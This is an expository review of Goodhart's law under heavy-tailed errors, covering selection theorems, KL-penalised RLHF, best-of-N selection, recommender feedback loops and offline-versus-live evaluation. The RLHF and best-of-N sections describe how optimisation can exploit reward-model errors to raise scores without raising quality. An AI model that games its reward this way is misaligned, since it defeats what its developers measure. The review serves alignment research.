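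The rule is much too strict as a general guide, though, because it assumes an independent power-law gap and a bounded goal. With a normal gap there is no point at which selection starts to do harm. Even where the assumptions hold, it gives only the order of magnitude. In the earlier table, with a correlation of 0.99, the average goal is still rising at 14% and peaks near 3.5%, and the top 1% still do better than the top 14%. (The paper treats the variance of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 as 1, when it is 1/12, and this makes the gaps in its formulas 12 times too large. The signs of its results do not depend on this.)

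The rule also requires knowing ρ, the correlation between the measure and the goal, which can't be computed when nobody measures the goal. Even if someone did measure it, a small sample of candidates would probably overstate ρ, because it would miss the rare extreme gaps between the measure and the goal.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle, because nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to make the real outcome worse. They consider the strong form a plausible default because they think a real gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. But the conditions for the strong form are also narrow, at least when the gap is independent of the goal. In that case, the gap must have a clearly heavier tail than the goal, and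 selection must be severe enough to reach that tail. The case for a general limit therefore rests mainly on gaps that depend on the goal.

### When worse candidates have larger gaps

When gap and goal are dependent, selection can do worse than chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem gives an example in which the average goal of the selected candidates falls without limit. Goal values are always negative and average −1, and worse values are exponentially rarer. The gap has an average of zero and the same variance for every candidate, so anyone who checked the test for bias or unequal accuracy would find nothing wrong. The gap's distribution differs between candidates only in its tail, whose index declines from 4 for the best candidates towards 3 for the worst, so very large positive gaps are relatively more common among bad candidates.

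Very bad candidates are rare, but they are more likely than good ones to get an enormous gap, and at a high enough threshold the second effect outweighs the first. At a threshold of m, the typical goal value of the candidates that pass is about 1 − √(ln m), which falls to minus infinity very slowly. It is about −2.7 at a threshold of a million and reaches −10 only when m is around 10⁵². The theorem establishes that the goal value has no floor once independence fails, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster from this particular mechanism.

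Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence more systematically, starting with bell curves. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the gap and c the covariance between them. At a high threshold m, the average goal of the selected candidates is about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If the goal's variance a is larger than the gap's variance b, then a + c is positive whatever their covariance c, and the average goal rises with the selection threshold. If b is larger, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, candidates that score m on the measure have an average goal value of −m/4, so raising the threshold makes the outcome steadily worse. But a + c is also the covariance between the measure and the goal, so in this case the two were negatively correlated before any selection. Under bell curves, a measure that correlates positively with the goal across all candidates never becomes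 harmful at high thresholds.

That reassurance does not hold when the gap is heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal is never negative, averages 1 and has an exponential distribution, while the gap follows a power law and tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the average goal of the selected candidates falls towards zero, the worst possible value. They use "strong" only for this outcome, a stricter usage than the one above.

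They also find, surprisingly, that a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. If η is the smallest possible gap and b now stands for the exponent of the gap's density, the average goal at a high threshold m is about (η/m)^(b − 1). At a threshold of ten times η, this is 1/100 for b = 3 and 1/10,000 for b = 5, which has the lighter tail. In this example, a gap of a given size is stronger evidence of a poor candidate when the tail is lighter.

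However, this comparison holds the threshold fixed, and fewer candidates pass it when the tail is lighter. The fraction that passes is also about (η/m) to the power b − 1, which is 1/100 in one case and 1/10,000 in the other. If engineers instead keep a fixed share of the candidates, the average goal among those kept is roughly equal to that share for any value of b. For example, the top 1% have an average goal of about 0.01, compared with 1 for the population. The harm here occurs because poor candidates get the large gaps, and the tail index hardly matters.

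### Penalties for straying from a known system

Engineers can limit how far a new system departs from one they trust, instead of limiting how many candidates they choose from. This is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Because the reward model predicts human ratings imperfectly, developers try to keep training from exploiting its mistakes by subtracting a penalty from the score. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P is the probability of an output under the new model and Q is its probability under the original.

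Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty gives no protection if the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's rewards follow a power law with tail index 3 and a minimum of 1. The average reward is then 1.5, and one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model that produces such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, doubles the average to about 3, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.013. Exploiting answers further out in the tail achieves the same gain with less divergence. If the new model instead produces answers that score above a million, one time in a million, the average still doubles, but the divergence is only 0.00003.

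This does not work with an exponential tail. Answers scoring above 1,000 would start out so rare that making them common enough to raise the average by 1 would require a divergence of about 1, and using a higher threshold would not reduce that divergence.

When the reward's heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while its answers are no better than the original model's. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty on divergence from the original model raises quality without limit. The first result shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement.

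They also used two open reward models to test whether errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice. When a chat model wrote 16,000 pieces of text, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. Rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked normal for the smaller reward model and were ambiguous for the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They then searched for inputs that Starling overrated. A model that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13, which is a very small gain for so large a divergence. The rewards therefore look light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

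Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training hard against small reward models eventually reduces true quality, which should not happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suspect that the errors do depend on quality. Whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tries to repair the penalty by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs that have become much more likely than before. In the example with index 3, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 7 for answers above 1,000 and about 14 for answers above a million, so exploiting the far tail incurs a larger penalty instead of a smaller one. The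 paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite when the tail falls like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, which is heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. This guarantee limits how far the reward can inflate but does not ensure that quality rises with it.

### The best of many

Developers of language models also use the kind of selection that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method for a true reward with an upper limit. When the reward model's error is independent of the true reward, the results agree with the earlier table. As N grows, the true reward of the selected answer approaches the maximum if the error is normal, levels off below it if the error has exponential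 tails, and returns to the average without selection if the error is heavy-tailed.

Their theorem also covers log-normal gaps, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could explore this case only by computer. In one of their calculations, the goal rose, fell and then rose to a new high, though they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. The theorem implies that any such recovery is temporary, because a log-normal tail is heavy enough to bring the goal back to its average eventually.

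How soon the decline begins depends on N and on how heavy the error's tail is. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t, a family of bell-shaped distributions with power-law tails, for N up to 512. With a tail index of 6 or less, the true reward peaked and then fell, whatever its overall correlation with the score. With an index of 30, it was still rising at N = 512. That tail is also heavy by definition, so the true reward must eventually fall, but only at a much larger N.

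They also prove that a trial with a limited number of candidates cannot rule out a decline when there are more. A choice among N candidates depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of scores, so a team that compares ten versions at a time will rarely encounter a defect confined to the top thousandth. If the team compares a thousand, the defect affects most of its choices, even though the measure and the kind of candidates haven't changed.

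Errors whose spread varies with true reward are worse than heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the error follows a bell curve at every level of true reward, but the curve is widest for bad answers. When N is large enough, the top-scoring answer is almost always a bad one, so best-of-N does worse than picking at random. In the simulations this happened within 512 candidates. Kwa and colleagues give a milder example in which an unbiased, light-tailed error affects only answers of middling quality. Extreme scores then almost always belong to middling answers, so best-of-N ends up selecting an answer of average quality.

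On real answers, such failures were uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question, and the few clear failures were all in code generation. This test provides little evidence about selection from larger sets of answers. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy did not clearly decline with any reward model given both question and answer. When one of these models was given only the answers, accuracy peaked with 4 answers and was six percentage points lower with 256.

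### Disasters among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang think the gap in a deployed recommender likely depends on the goal. If it does, the theorems for independent gaps do not apply. When test scores stay within ordinary bounds, only a very bad version of the recommender can have a very large positive gap, so the dependence is close to complete.

They conclude, in a discussion they call somewhat speculative, that the danger may depend on whether terrible outcomes are more extreme than wonderful ones. It also depends on which scores the terrible outcomes get. Suppose all scores are between 0 and 1, most versions have a goal value close to their score, and one version in a thousand is a disaster with a goal value of −1,000. We choose a version from the top 1% of scores. If disasters are equally common at every score, the chance of choosing one is still one in a thousand. If they all score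 badly, the chance is zero. If whatever makes a version disastrous also raises its score, so that every disaster is in the top 1%, the chance rises to one in ten.

The gap has almost the same distribution in all three cases, since one version in a thousand has a gap of about 1,000 and the rest have small gaps. Measuring the tail of the gap is therefore not enough to show whether selection is dangerous. We would also need to know whether the disastrous versions score well, which is plausible for a version that creates a habit but much less plausible for one that bores people.

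## Can a feedback loop make the gap heavy-tailed?

The theorems about heavy-tailed gaps take the tail as given. To illustrate how a feedback loop might produce one, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender and a user whose taste shifts towards what she has already seen.

### A user who adapts to what she sees

Each item in the simulation is a single number, x. The user has an intrinsic preference θ, which is 0.2, but what she wants after t rounds also depends on the items she has seen:

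θ_t = (αθ + x_1 + … + x_t)/(α + t)

The paper calls α an addiction coefficient, though a larger α makes the user harder to influence. After 100 rounds, the user's intrinsic preference still has a third of the weight if α is 50, but less than 5% if α is 5.

After each item the user says whether she would like a higher or a lower number, and the recommender moves by ω/t in that direction. The candidate algorithms differ only in ω, the size of the first step. The user's satisfaction over 100 rounds is the sum of

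1/(0.00001 + (θ_t − x_t)²)

so a round scores highly if the item is very close to what she wants at that moment.

The measure M is this total with α = 50, and the goal G is the same total with α = 5, so the test underestimates how easily the user adapts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω from a log-normal distribution, with half of them between about 0.13 and 7.6. The correlation between M and G was 0.8. The highest value of M was 61,099, at ω = 0.19, where G was only 986. The highest value of G was 56,539, at ω = 0.31, so choosing ω by M would have lost 98% of the achievable G. The gaps between M and G also looked heavy-tailed when plotted.

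They add that the example is not "compelling evidence" that Goodhart's law applies in practice, only a suggestion that one cannot exclude the risk.

### Where the extreme scores come from

The analysis under this heading is not in the paper. It suggests that the extreme scores come mostly from the formula for satisfaction and would occur even without a feedback loop.

The miss is θ_t − x_t. If misses are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the satisfaction from one round exceeds 100 when the miss is within about 0.1 of zero, which happens 10% of the time. It exceeds 10,000 when the miss is within about 0.0095 of zero, which happens just under 1% of the time. A threshold 100 times higher is therefore only about ten times less likely to be exceeded, which is a power law with a tail index of 1/2. Any smooth spread of misses around zero gives the same index, because the chance of a miss smaller in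 size than m is proportional to m when m is small, while satisfaction is about 1/m². The power law ends at 100,000, the satisfaction from a perfect hit, so the total looks heavy-tailed over a wide range but strictly has no heavy tail.

A small error in estimating what a user wants is then enough to produce a huge gap. For an item at 0.19, the formula gives a score of about 22,000 if the user wants 0.196 and about 2,400 if she wants 0.17. These are roughly her preferences in the second round with α = 50 and α = 5, if the first item is 0 and ω is 0.19. But the formula would give the same two scores if each preference were fixed for life and the test had estimated it wrongly. If satisfaction were instead 1 minus the squared difference between the item and her preference, the scores would be 0.99996 and 0.9996, and the gap would nearly vanish even with the feedback loop.

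The loop is also present in both M and G. The measure here is a forecast that allows for the user's adaptation but gets the strength of that adaptation wrong. This is a different problem from the one in the conjecture, because the measure isn't a test on data from before deployment.

Another problem is that the formula compares each item with the altered preference, θ_t. If a recommender showed this user items at 0.5 for long enough, she would come to want something close to 0.5, and the formula would count her as satisfied. So the goal doesn't account for the harm one would worry about in a habit-forming recommender. A goal that compared items with her intrinsic preference of 0.2 would at least account for the change.

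Finally, the printed results don't follow from the printed equations. The rule for the next item divides by t, so it is undefined at t = 0, where the simulation starts. The obvious repair is to make the first item 0 and apply the rule from round 1. With ω = 0.19, each later miss is then at most 0.19/(t − 1), whether α is 5 or 50, because the recommender always steps towards the current preference and the steps shrink. Adding up the satisfaction that this guarantees gives at least 3.7 million on the goal, out of a possible 10 million, where the paper reports 986. If the printed totals are really averages per round, the guaranteed figure is at least 37,000, which is still nowhere near 986. The code probably differed from the description in some further way. (The paper also gives the setting with the best goal value exactly the same score on the measure, 56,539, which looks like a copying error.)

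The simulation is therefore weak evidence that feedback loops cause heavy-tailed gaps. The evidence that other kinds of loops produce heavy tails is much stronger.

### When popularity attracts more popularity

The best-known such loop is preferential attachment, in which new links go mostly to items that already have many. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz solved a simple version in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*. Items arrive one at a time, and each links to one earlier item, as when a new scientific paper cites an old one. The chance of choosing an item with k links is proportional to k^γ, where γ is the strength of the reinforcement.

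With γ = 0, new items link to existing ones regardless of popularity. One item in 512 has at least ten links, and practically none has a hundred. With γ = 1, an item's chance of getting a new link is proportional to the number it already has, and the share of items with at least k links is 2/(k(k + 1)). One item in 55 then has at least ten links, and one in 5,050 has at least a hundred. For large k, the share falls as 1/k², so the tail index is 2.

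The power law requires linear reinforcement, at least for popular items. If γ is between 0 and 1, the tail is a stretched exponential, which is heavy by the usual definition but thinner than any power law. If γ is above 1, a single item collects nearly all the links. With γ = 3, there is a 27% chance that the first item receives every link ever made.

Small changes to the rule also affect the index. If the chance is proportional to k for items with two or more links, but items with one link are three times as attractive as that rule would make them, the index rises from 2 to 3.

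It is hard to tell from data which case applies. Krapivsky and colleagues note that for γ between about 0.8 and 1 the distributions barely differ up to a thousand links. In a set of 783,339 papers, the most cited had 8,904 citations, a count consistent with both a γ of about 0.86 and a power law with index 1.5. The gaps of a few hundred candidate algorithms would provide much less evidence, even if they seemed to form a straight line on logarithmic axes.

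Recommender users often don't know how popular an item is, but they do see its rank in a list. Fortunato, Flammini and Menczer, in *Scale-free network growth by ranking*, therefore made the chance of a link to an item proportional to R^(−s), where R is the item's rank. They found that this produces a power law with tail index 1/s for any positive s, so the reinforcement no longer needs one exact strength. This holds even when items are ranked by a fixed quality unrelated to links. From search-engine logs, they estimated that clicks fall off as R^(−1.6). After allowing for the varying length of result lists, they predicted a tail index of 1.1 for links to web pages, which matched earlier measurements of the web.

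Janssen and Prałat (2009), in *Rank-Based Attachment Leads to Power Law Graphs*, proved the result for s between 0 and 1, with items ranked by links, by age with the oldest first, or by a random label. They also considered a list that puts the newest item first, which is unlikely to produce a heavy tail. Among a million items, the most linked would then have on the order of 14 links, the natural logarithm of a million. With s = 0.5 and the oldest item first, the top item would have about a thousand. So whether a loop produces a heavy tail can depend on how the platform sorts the list.

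These models also need a constant supply of new items. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, prove that if the set of items is fixed and higher-ranked items gain more on average, the ranking eventually stops changing. For example, suppose people choose between songs A and B in proportion to their weights, which are 1 and 1.2, and whichever song is ahead gets a bonus of 1 added to its weight. Without the bonus, A would get 45% of the plays. If A takes the lead early and keeps it, its share settles at 2/3.2, or 62.5%, even though B is the better song. If B keeps the lead, A's share settles at 31%. With a bonus of only 0.1, B always ends up ahead.

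A forecast of A's share based on unaided choices would be wrong by 14 or 17 percentage points, and no amount of extra data on people's tastes would show the direction of the error. But the error has only two possible values, so a feedback loop can make an outcome unpredictable without making its distribution heavy-tailed.

### Eight versions of the same chart

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this kind of loop on real people. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by almost unknown bands. Participants who chose to listen to a song had to rate it and could then download it.

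The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. Each of two experiments had about 700 people per world and about 1,400 in the independent group. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

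In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order on a grid. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. They were also less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The second experiment listed the songs in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first. Inequality and unpredictability were higher than in the first experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

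The comparisons within each experiment are strong evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to see the download counts or not. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker, because the share of women rose from 36% to 74% and the layout changed for everyone. Sorting by downloads also puts popular songs where people look first, so some participants may have clicked on the top song without caring what others thought. This hardly matters for a recommender, since a list sorted by popularity is itself a simple recommender, and the feedback loop occurs whatever people's reasons for clicking.

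The first experiment can't show whether the loop produced a power law, because each world had only about 830 downloads spread over 48 songs, too few to estimate a tail. Salganik and colleagues report that inequality was fairly stable as more people took part, so a longer run would probably not have made it much more extreme. They expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than in the experiment, where each person saw a few dozen songs only once.

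### Growth by random multiples

A loop that repeatedly changes one quantity can also produce a power law. Suppose that in each round a quantity X changes to AX + B, where A and B are random. Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that X can settle into a distribution with a power-law tail even if A and B have light tails. *Large deviations for solutions to stochastic recurrence equations under Kesten's condition* (2013) calls this one of the most interesting results about the equation.

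One can find the tail index κ with a short calculation. When X is very large, B makes little difference, so X exceeds x in the next round if it now exceeds x/A. If the chance of exceeding x is about c/x^κ, then the chance in the next round is about E[A^κ] × c/x^κ, where E stands for the average. In a settled distribution the two chances are equal, so

E[A^κ] = 1

For example, if A is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, κ is 1, because 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1. If A is 1.4 or 0.5, κ is about 1.47. *Stable limits for sums of dependent infinite variance random variables* (2009) gives the exact conditions. The main one is that the average of log A is negative, so X typically shrinks, but A must also sometimes exceed 1. X then reaches an extreme value through an unusually long run of growth. The tail is a power law because growth is proportional to X, so X is as likely to double again from a high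 level as from a moderate one.

The table shows how the index depends on the growth in good rounds when A is 0.5 in the other half of the rounds.

| A in good rounds | Tail index κ | A tenfold higher threshold divides the chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 1.47 | 30 |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 160 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 3,700 |

If A never exceeds 1 and the added shocks B are not heavy-tailed, the tail is exponential or thinner. *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015) credits this result to Goldie and Grübel.

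The simplest of the earlier models of a user's interest has the same form, but its multiplier is fixed, so it gives no power law. Suppose instead that a user's daily viewing rises by 40% in half the weeks, when the recommendations happen to suit her, and halves in the rest. It also gains 2 minutes every week. Her viewing then averages 40 minutes a day in the long run, and its distribution has a tail index of about 1.47. If many users behave like this independently, the distribution of viewing across users has the same tail. The tail must end somewhere, because a day has only 1,440 minutes, 36 times the average.

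Another example, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite, comes from financial markets. In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009) simulate investment funds that borrow to buy an asset when it is cheap. Banks cap each fund's leverage, which is the value of its holdings divided by its own money. Suppose the cap is 10 and a fund holds $100 of the asset, $90 of it bought with borrowed money. If the price falls by 5%, the holdings are worth $95 and the fund still owes $90. Only $5 is now its own, so it must sell $45 of the asset to get back to the cap. When many funds sell at once, the price falls further and they have to sell more.

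Without borrowing, price changes in the simulation were close to a bell curve. With leverage capped at 10, large falls followed a power law with an index of about 2.5. Crashes usually began with an ordinary shock that the forced selling then amplified. The result may depend on how closely prices are tied to an underlying value. In a different model, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) finds that leverage produces such tails only when that tie is weak.

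The funds also show how selection can favour the candidates most exposed to a disaster. Between crashes, the funds that borrowed more earned higher returns, so investors moved money to them. In one run with ten funds, two crashes wiped out all but the two most cautious. Someone choosing a fund by recent returns would have tended to pick one that was about to fail.

### From items and users to algorithms

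All these tails describe how a quantity varies across items, users or time, but the theorems require a heavy tail across candidate algorithms.

A heavy tail across users doesn't easily carry over to M and G, because they are averages over many people. For the power law with index 3 and a minimum of 1, the chance that one user exceeds the mean by more than 10 is about one in 1,500. For the average of a million independent users to exceed the mean by 10, a single user would typically have to exceed it by about ten million, and the chance that any of them does is about one in a million billion. The average still has a power-law tail with the same index, but values in that tail are far too unlikely to matter.

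The Music Lab experiments show something similar for items. Individual songs did much better in some worlds than in others, but downloads per person hardly depended on whether people could see the download counts. In the first experiment, people downloaded an average of 1.16 songs in the eight worlds with visible counts and 1.10 in the independent group. In the second, the averages were 1.41 and 1.52. A platform measuring total downloads would have seen a difference of 6% or 7%, even though it could not have predicted the hits.

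Averaging over users doesn't help if they all move together, which could happen because they share one model that engineers retrain on everyone's data. The earlier watch-time example shows how this could create a heavy tail across algorithms. If the model predicts θ hours, people watch 1 + rθ hours, and with repeated retraining their viewing settles at 1/(1 − r). Suppose r differs between candidate algorithms and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Viewing settles above x hours if r is greater than 1 − 1/x, which is true for a fraction 1/x of the candidates. This is a power law with index 1, even though none of the example's inputs is heavy-tailed.

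Whether the feedback loop also makes the gap heavy-tailed depends on how the extra viewing affects the goal, G. If people neither gain nor lose from it, G and the gap stay the same. If the first hour adds 1 to G and each further hour subtracts 1, G is 2 − 1/(1 − r). An offline test on today's users predicts one hour for every candidate, and so a G of 1. The gap is then 1/(1 − r) − 1, which has the same heavy tail.

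This version of the conjecture is coherent, but it requires candidates very close to the point where the loop stops settling. If r never exceeds 0.5, viewing at most doubles, so there is no heavy tail. Small edits to a recommender with a weak loop probably wouldn't produce candidates close enough to that point. Even with larger edits, the tail would end at 24 hours of viewing a day, though harm per hour might keep rising.

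In this example, the offline test gives every candidate the same score, so it neither favours nor avoids the dangerous ones, but an A/B test that measures watch time favours them. A candidate with r = 0.9 raises viewing from 1 hour to 1.9 soon after its first launch, which the company would see as an enormous success. A live test might therefore add the link between high scores and bad outcomes that the offline test lacks.

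Nobody seems to have checked whether real candidates are distributed like this. The market simulations with shoppers and music listeners compared at most eight recommenders, which is too few to learn anything about a tail. Records of A/B tests are closer to the data needed because each result belongs to one version, and a fat tail in those results would make the conjecture more plausible. But each result measures a version's effect on engagement over a week or so. To estimate the tail of the gap, a company would need the long-run outcomes of hundreds or thousands of versions, including many that it would normally reject before launch.

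## How well do tests on past data predict live results?

Several research groups have compared offline scores with measures closer to true performance, such as live sales or people's ratings of randomly chosen items. Most of these comparisons cover current users over a short period, so they measure the estimation part of the gap.

### How the old system biases the log

Suppose a music service showed song A to 900 listeners and song B to 100. A tenth of the first group liked A and a fifth of the second liked B, so the log holds 90 likes for A and 20 for B. If an offline test counts how often a model's top pick is a song the user liked, a model that recommends A to everyone is right 90 times out of 110, and one that recommends B to everyone is right only 20 times, even though listeners like B twice as often when they are shown it. If the service had shown each song to 500 listeners, the log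 would hold 50 likes for A and 100 for B, and the model that recommends B would score higher.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, compare this problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Their example is a medical study in which treatment A for kidney stones succeeded more often than treatment B on small stones (93% against 87%) and on large stones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). Doctors had used A mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. They argue that the old system in a recommender distorts the comparison in a similar way, by showing some items much more often than others.

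One study tested two common models, BPR and WMF, on about 200,000 film ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. It scored them with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for liked items placed nearer the top of a model's list. BPR scored 0.373 and WMF scored 0.369. The study then separated out the four most-rated films, which accounted for 1% of the ratings. BPR led by 0.695 to 0.418 on those films, but WMF led by 0.350 to 0.339 on the other 99% of ratings.

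This example shows that four films can decide the comparison. Whether they should depends on why so many people rated them. BPR's advantage on these films is real if they are simply very good, but not if people rated them mostly because the old system kept showing them. Strictly speaking, this isn't Simpson's paradox, because neither model wins in both groups.

Ratings of randomly selected items can help answer this question. In a dataset from Yahoo's music service, 5,400 users also rated ten randomly selected songs. Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models by the ordinary offline test and again by a test on the ratings of those songs. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.62, so the rankings agreed on about 81% of pairs. When the offline test left out the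 five most popular of the 1,000 songs, tau rose to 0.72.

On Coat, a small dataset in which 290 people rated coats, tau was only 0.20, which means agreement on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Leaving out five coats raised tau to 0.51. However, the biased ratings in Coat were of coats that people had picked for themselves, so much of the bias may come from shoppers' own choices. Random ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they measure how well a model orders ten arbitrary songs, whereas a live recommender shows only its top picks from the whole catalogue.

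*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compared offline tests with users' stated interest in films. Several algorithms proposed films to 51 active MovieLens users, who then said how interested they were in watching them. The researchers ranked 97 recommender configurations by these answers and by various offline tests on ordinary ratings. For finding ten films that a user was very interested in, the best offline test had a tau of 0.29, meaning it ordered about 65% of pairs of configurations the same way as the users' answers. For lists of a hundred films, the best tau was 0.43 (about 72% of pairs). The researchers suggest that ordinary ratings may be better at revealing which models put good films somewhere in a long list than which models put them at the very top. No test design was best for every purpose.

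Two of the models that did best with these users ranked only 22nd and 23rd in their best offline tests. A company that live-tested only its top ten models would have dropped both. The offline tests underestimated these models, so the gap was negative. This kind of error leads a company to reject good recommenders rather than launch bad ones.

### Comparisons with live results

Offline tests predicted live results much better at Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studied 114 pairs of models that rank products in search results. In the live test, Amazon showed each shopper a single list that merged the two models' rankings, a method called interleaving, and compared the number of units sold from each ranking. The offline test replayed about two million recent searches and gave a model a higher score for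 ranking purchased products near the top. The best offline measures agreed with the live test about which model was better in 107 of the 114 pairs (94%), and in 98 of the 101 pairs (97%) where the difference in sales was statistically significant.

This was probably an easy case because shoppers who type in a search have already told the system what they want, and the offline and live measures both counted purchases. Agreement fell sharply, to 75% at best, when the researchers replaced purchases in the offline measures with purchase rates, which are purchases divided by the number of times Amazon showed the product, corrected for its position on the page. One possible reason is that the live measure was total units sold, and popular products account for many of those.

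Interleaving also excludes nearly all of the gap caused by feedback, because both models serve the same shopper at the same moment. If one model changed her habits, the change would affect the sales of both.

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) report an experiment at the online retailer OTTO. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, OTTO served five settings of this model to five random groups of users, showing each group recommendations about 5.3 million times. The main offline measure was recall, the share of logged clicks that went to an item in the model's top 20 suggestions.

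A setting with 1% higher recall had a click rate about 0.9% higher (95% confidence interval 0.87% to 0.93%), but the share of those clicks that led to an order was about 0.2% lower. To predict units sold, Wilm and Normann multiplied recall by the share of clicked items in the top 20 that people went on to order. When this combined score was 1% higher, units sold were about 0.76% higher (0.56% to 0.97%).

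The narrow intervals are somewhat misleading, because the analysis treats 26.5 million impressions as separate observations. For judging offline measures, the experiment has only five data points, all on a single scale from favouring clicks to favouring orders. Any measure that rises steadily along that scale would also have predicted clicks. The experiment is good evidence that recall tracks clicks when engineers adjust this model, but it gives little guidance on choosing between different kinds of model.

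A recent comparison outside shopping is less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a system that suggests code edits to programmers, and compares its offline scores with live results in two phases of development. The rank correlation between one offline measure and how often programmers dismissed suggestions had a 95% interval from −0.95 to −0.09 in one phase and from −0.92 to 0.34 in the other. Another association changed sign between the phases. The paper concludes that its results suggest hypotheses about particular outcomes but do not validate an offline ranking of models.

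*Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018) describes an earlier study of a recommender for research literature, in which offline accuracy correlated moderately with click rates but failed to predict them in several cases.

None of these comparisons isolates the feedback part of the gap, but a simulation can. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran 11 recommenders in six simulated environments. They drew the offline data at random from all pairs of users and items, so it was not biased towards an earlier system. In all six environments, recommenders with better offline scores earned higher average ratings after deployment, but past a certain point, higher offline scores brought little improvement.

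In one of the environments, seeing an item made a user like its topic more and other topics less. A recommender that showed everyone the most popular items did about as badly in the offline test as one that chose at random. In deployment, it did no better than chance when tastes were fixed, but it earned much higher ratings when tastes could change, because it pushed users towards a few topics. By the end, average liking for two topics had risen from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. The offline test had underestimated this recommender, so the feedback part of its gap was negative. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, users rated items by their altered tastes, so the higher ratings don't show that users were better off. The same changes in taste made another recommender, CF-NADE, do worse.

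| Study | What the offline score was compared with | Part of the gap | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jadidinejad and colleagues | Ratings of random items | Estimation | Order of 104 models |
| Parajuli and colleagues | Stated interest in films | Estimation | Order of 97 configurations |
| Wang and colleagues | Units sold, with interleaving | Estimation | Direction in 114 pairs |
| Wilm and Normann | Clicks and orders over two weeks | Mostly estimation | Slopes from five settings |
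| Krauth and colleagues | Simulated ratings over time | Feedback | Correlations among 11 recommenders |

These results do not show how often very large gaps between tested and live performance occur. Amazon's offline measure would have had the same 97% agreement whether it was wrong about three pairs slightly or by a factor of ten. Close agreement does not rule out a heavy tail either, since the gap in the earlier power-law example had one even though the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.99. A hundred or so models are too few to show whether the gap has such a tail in real recommenders.

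### Reweighting the log

Since the bias in a log comes from what the old system showed, engineers can try to undo it by giving more weight to items that the old system rarely showed. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that the old system would show a given item to a given user. In the notation of Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, each logged outcome Y gets the weight

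W = (chance that the new system shows the item)/(chance that the old system showed it)

If Y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the average of W × Y over the whole log estimates the click rate under the new system.

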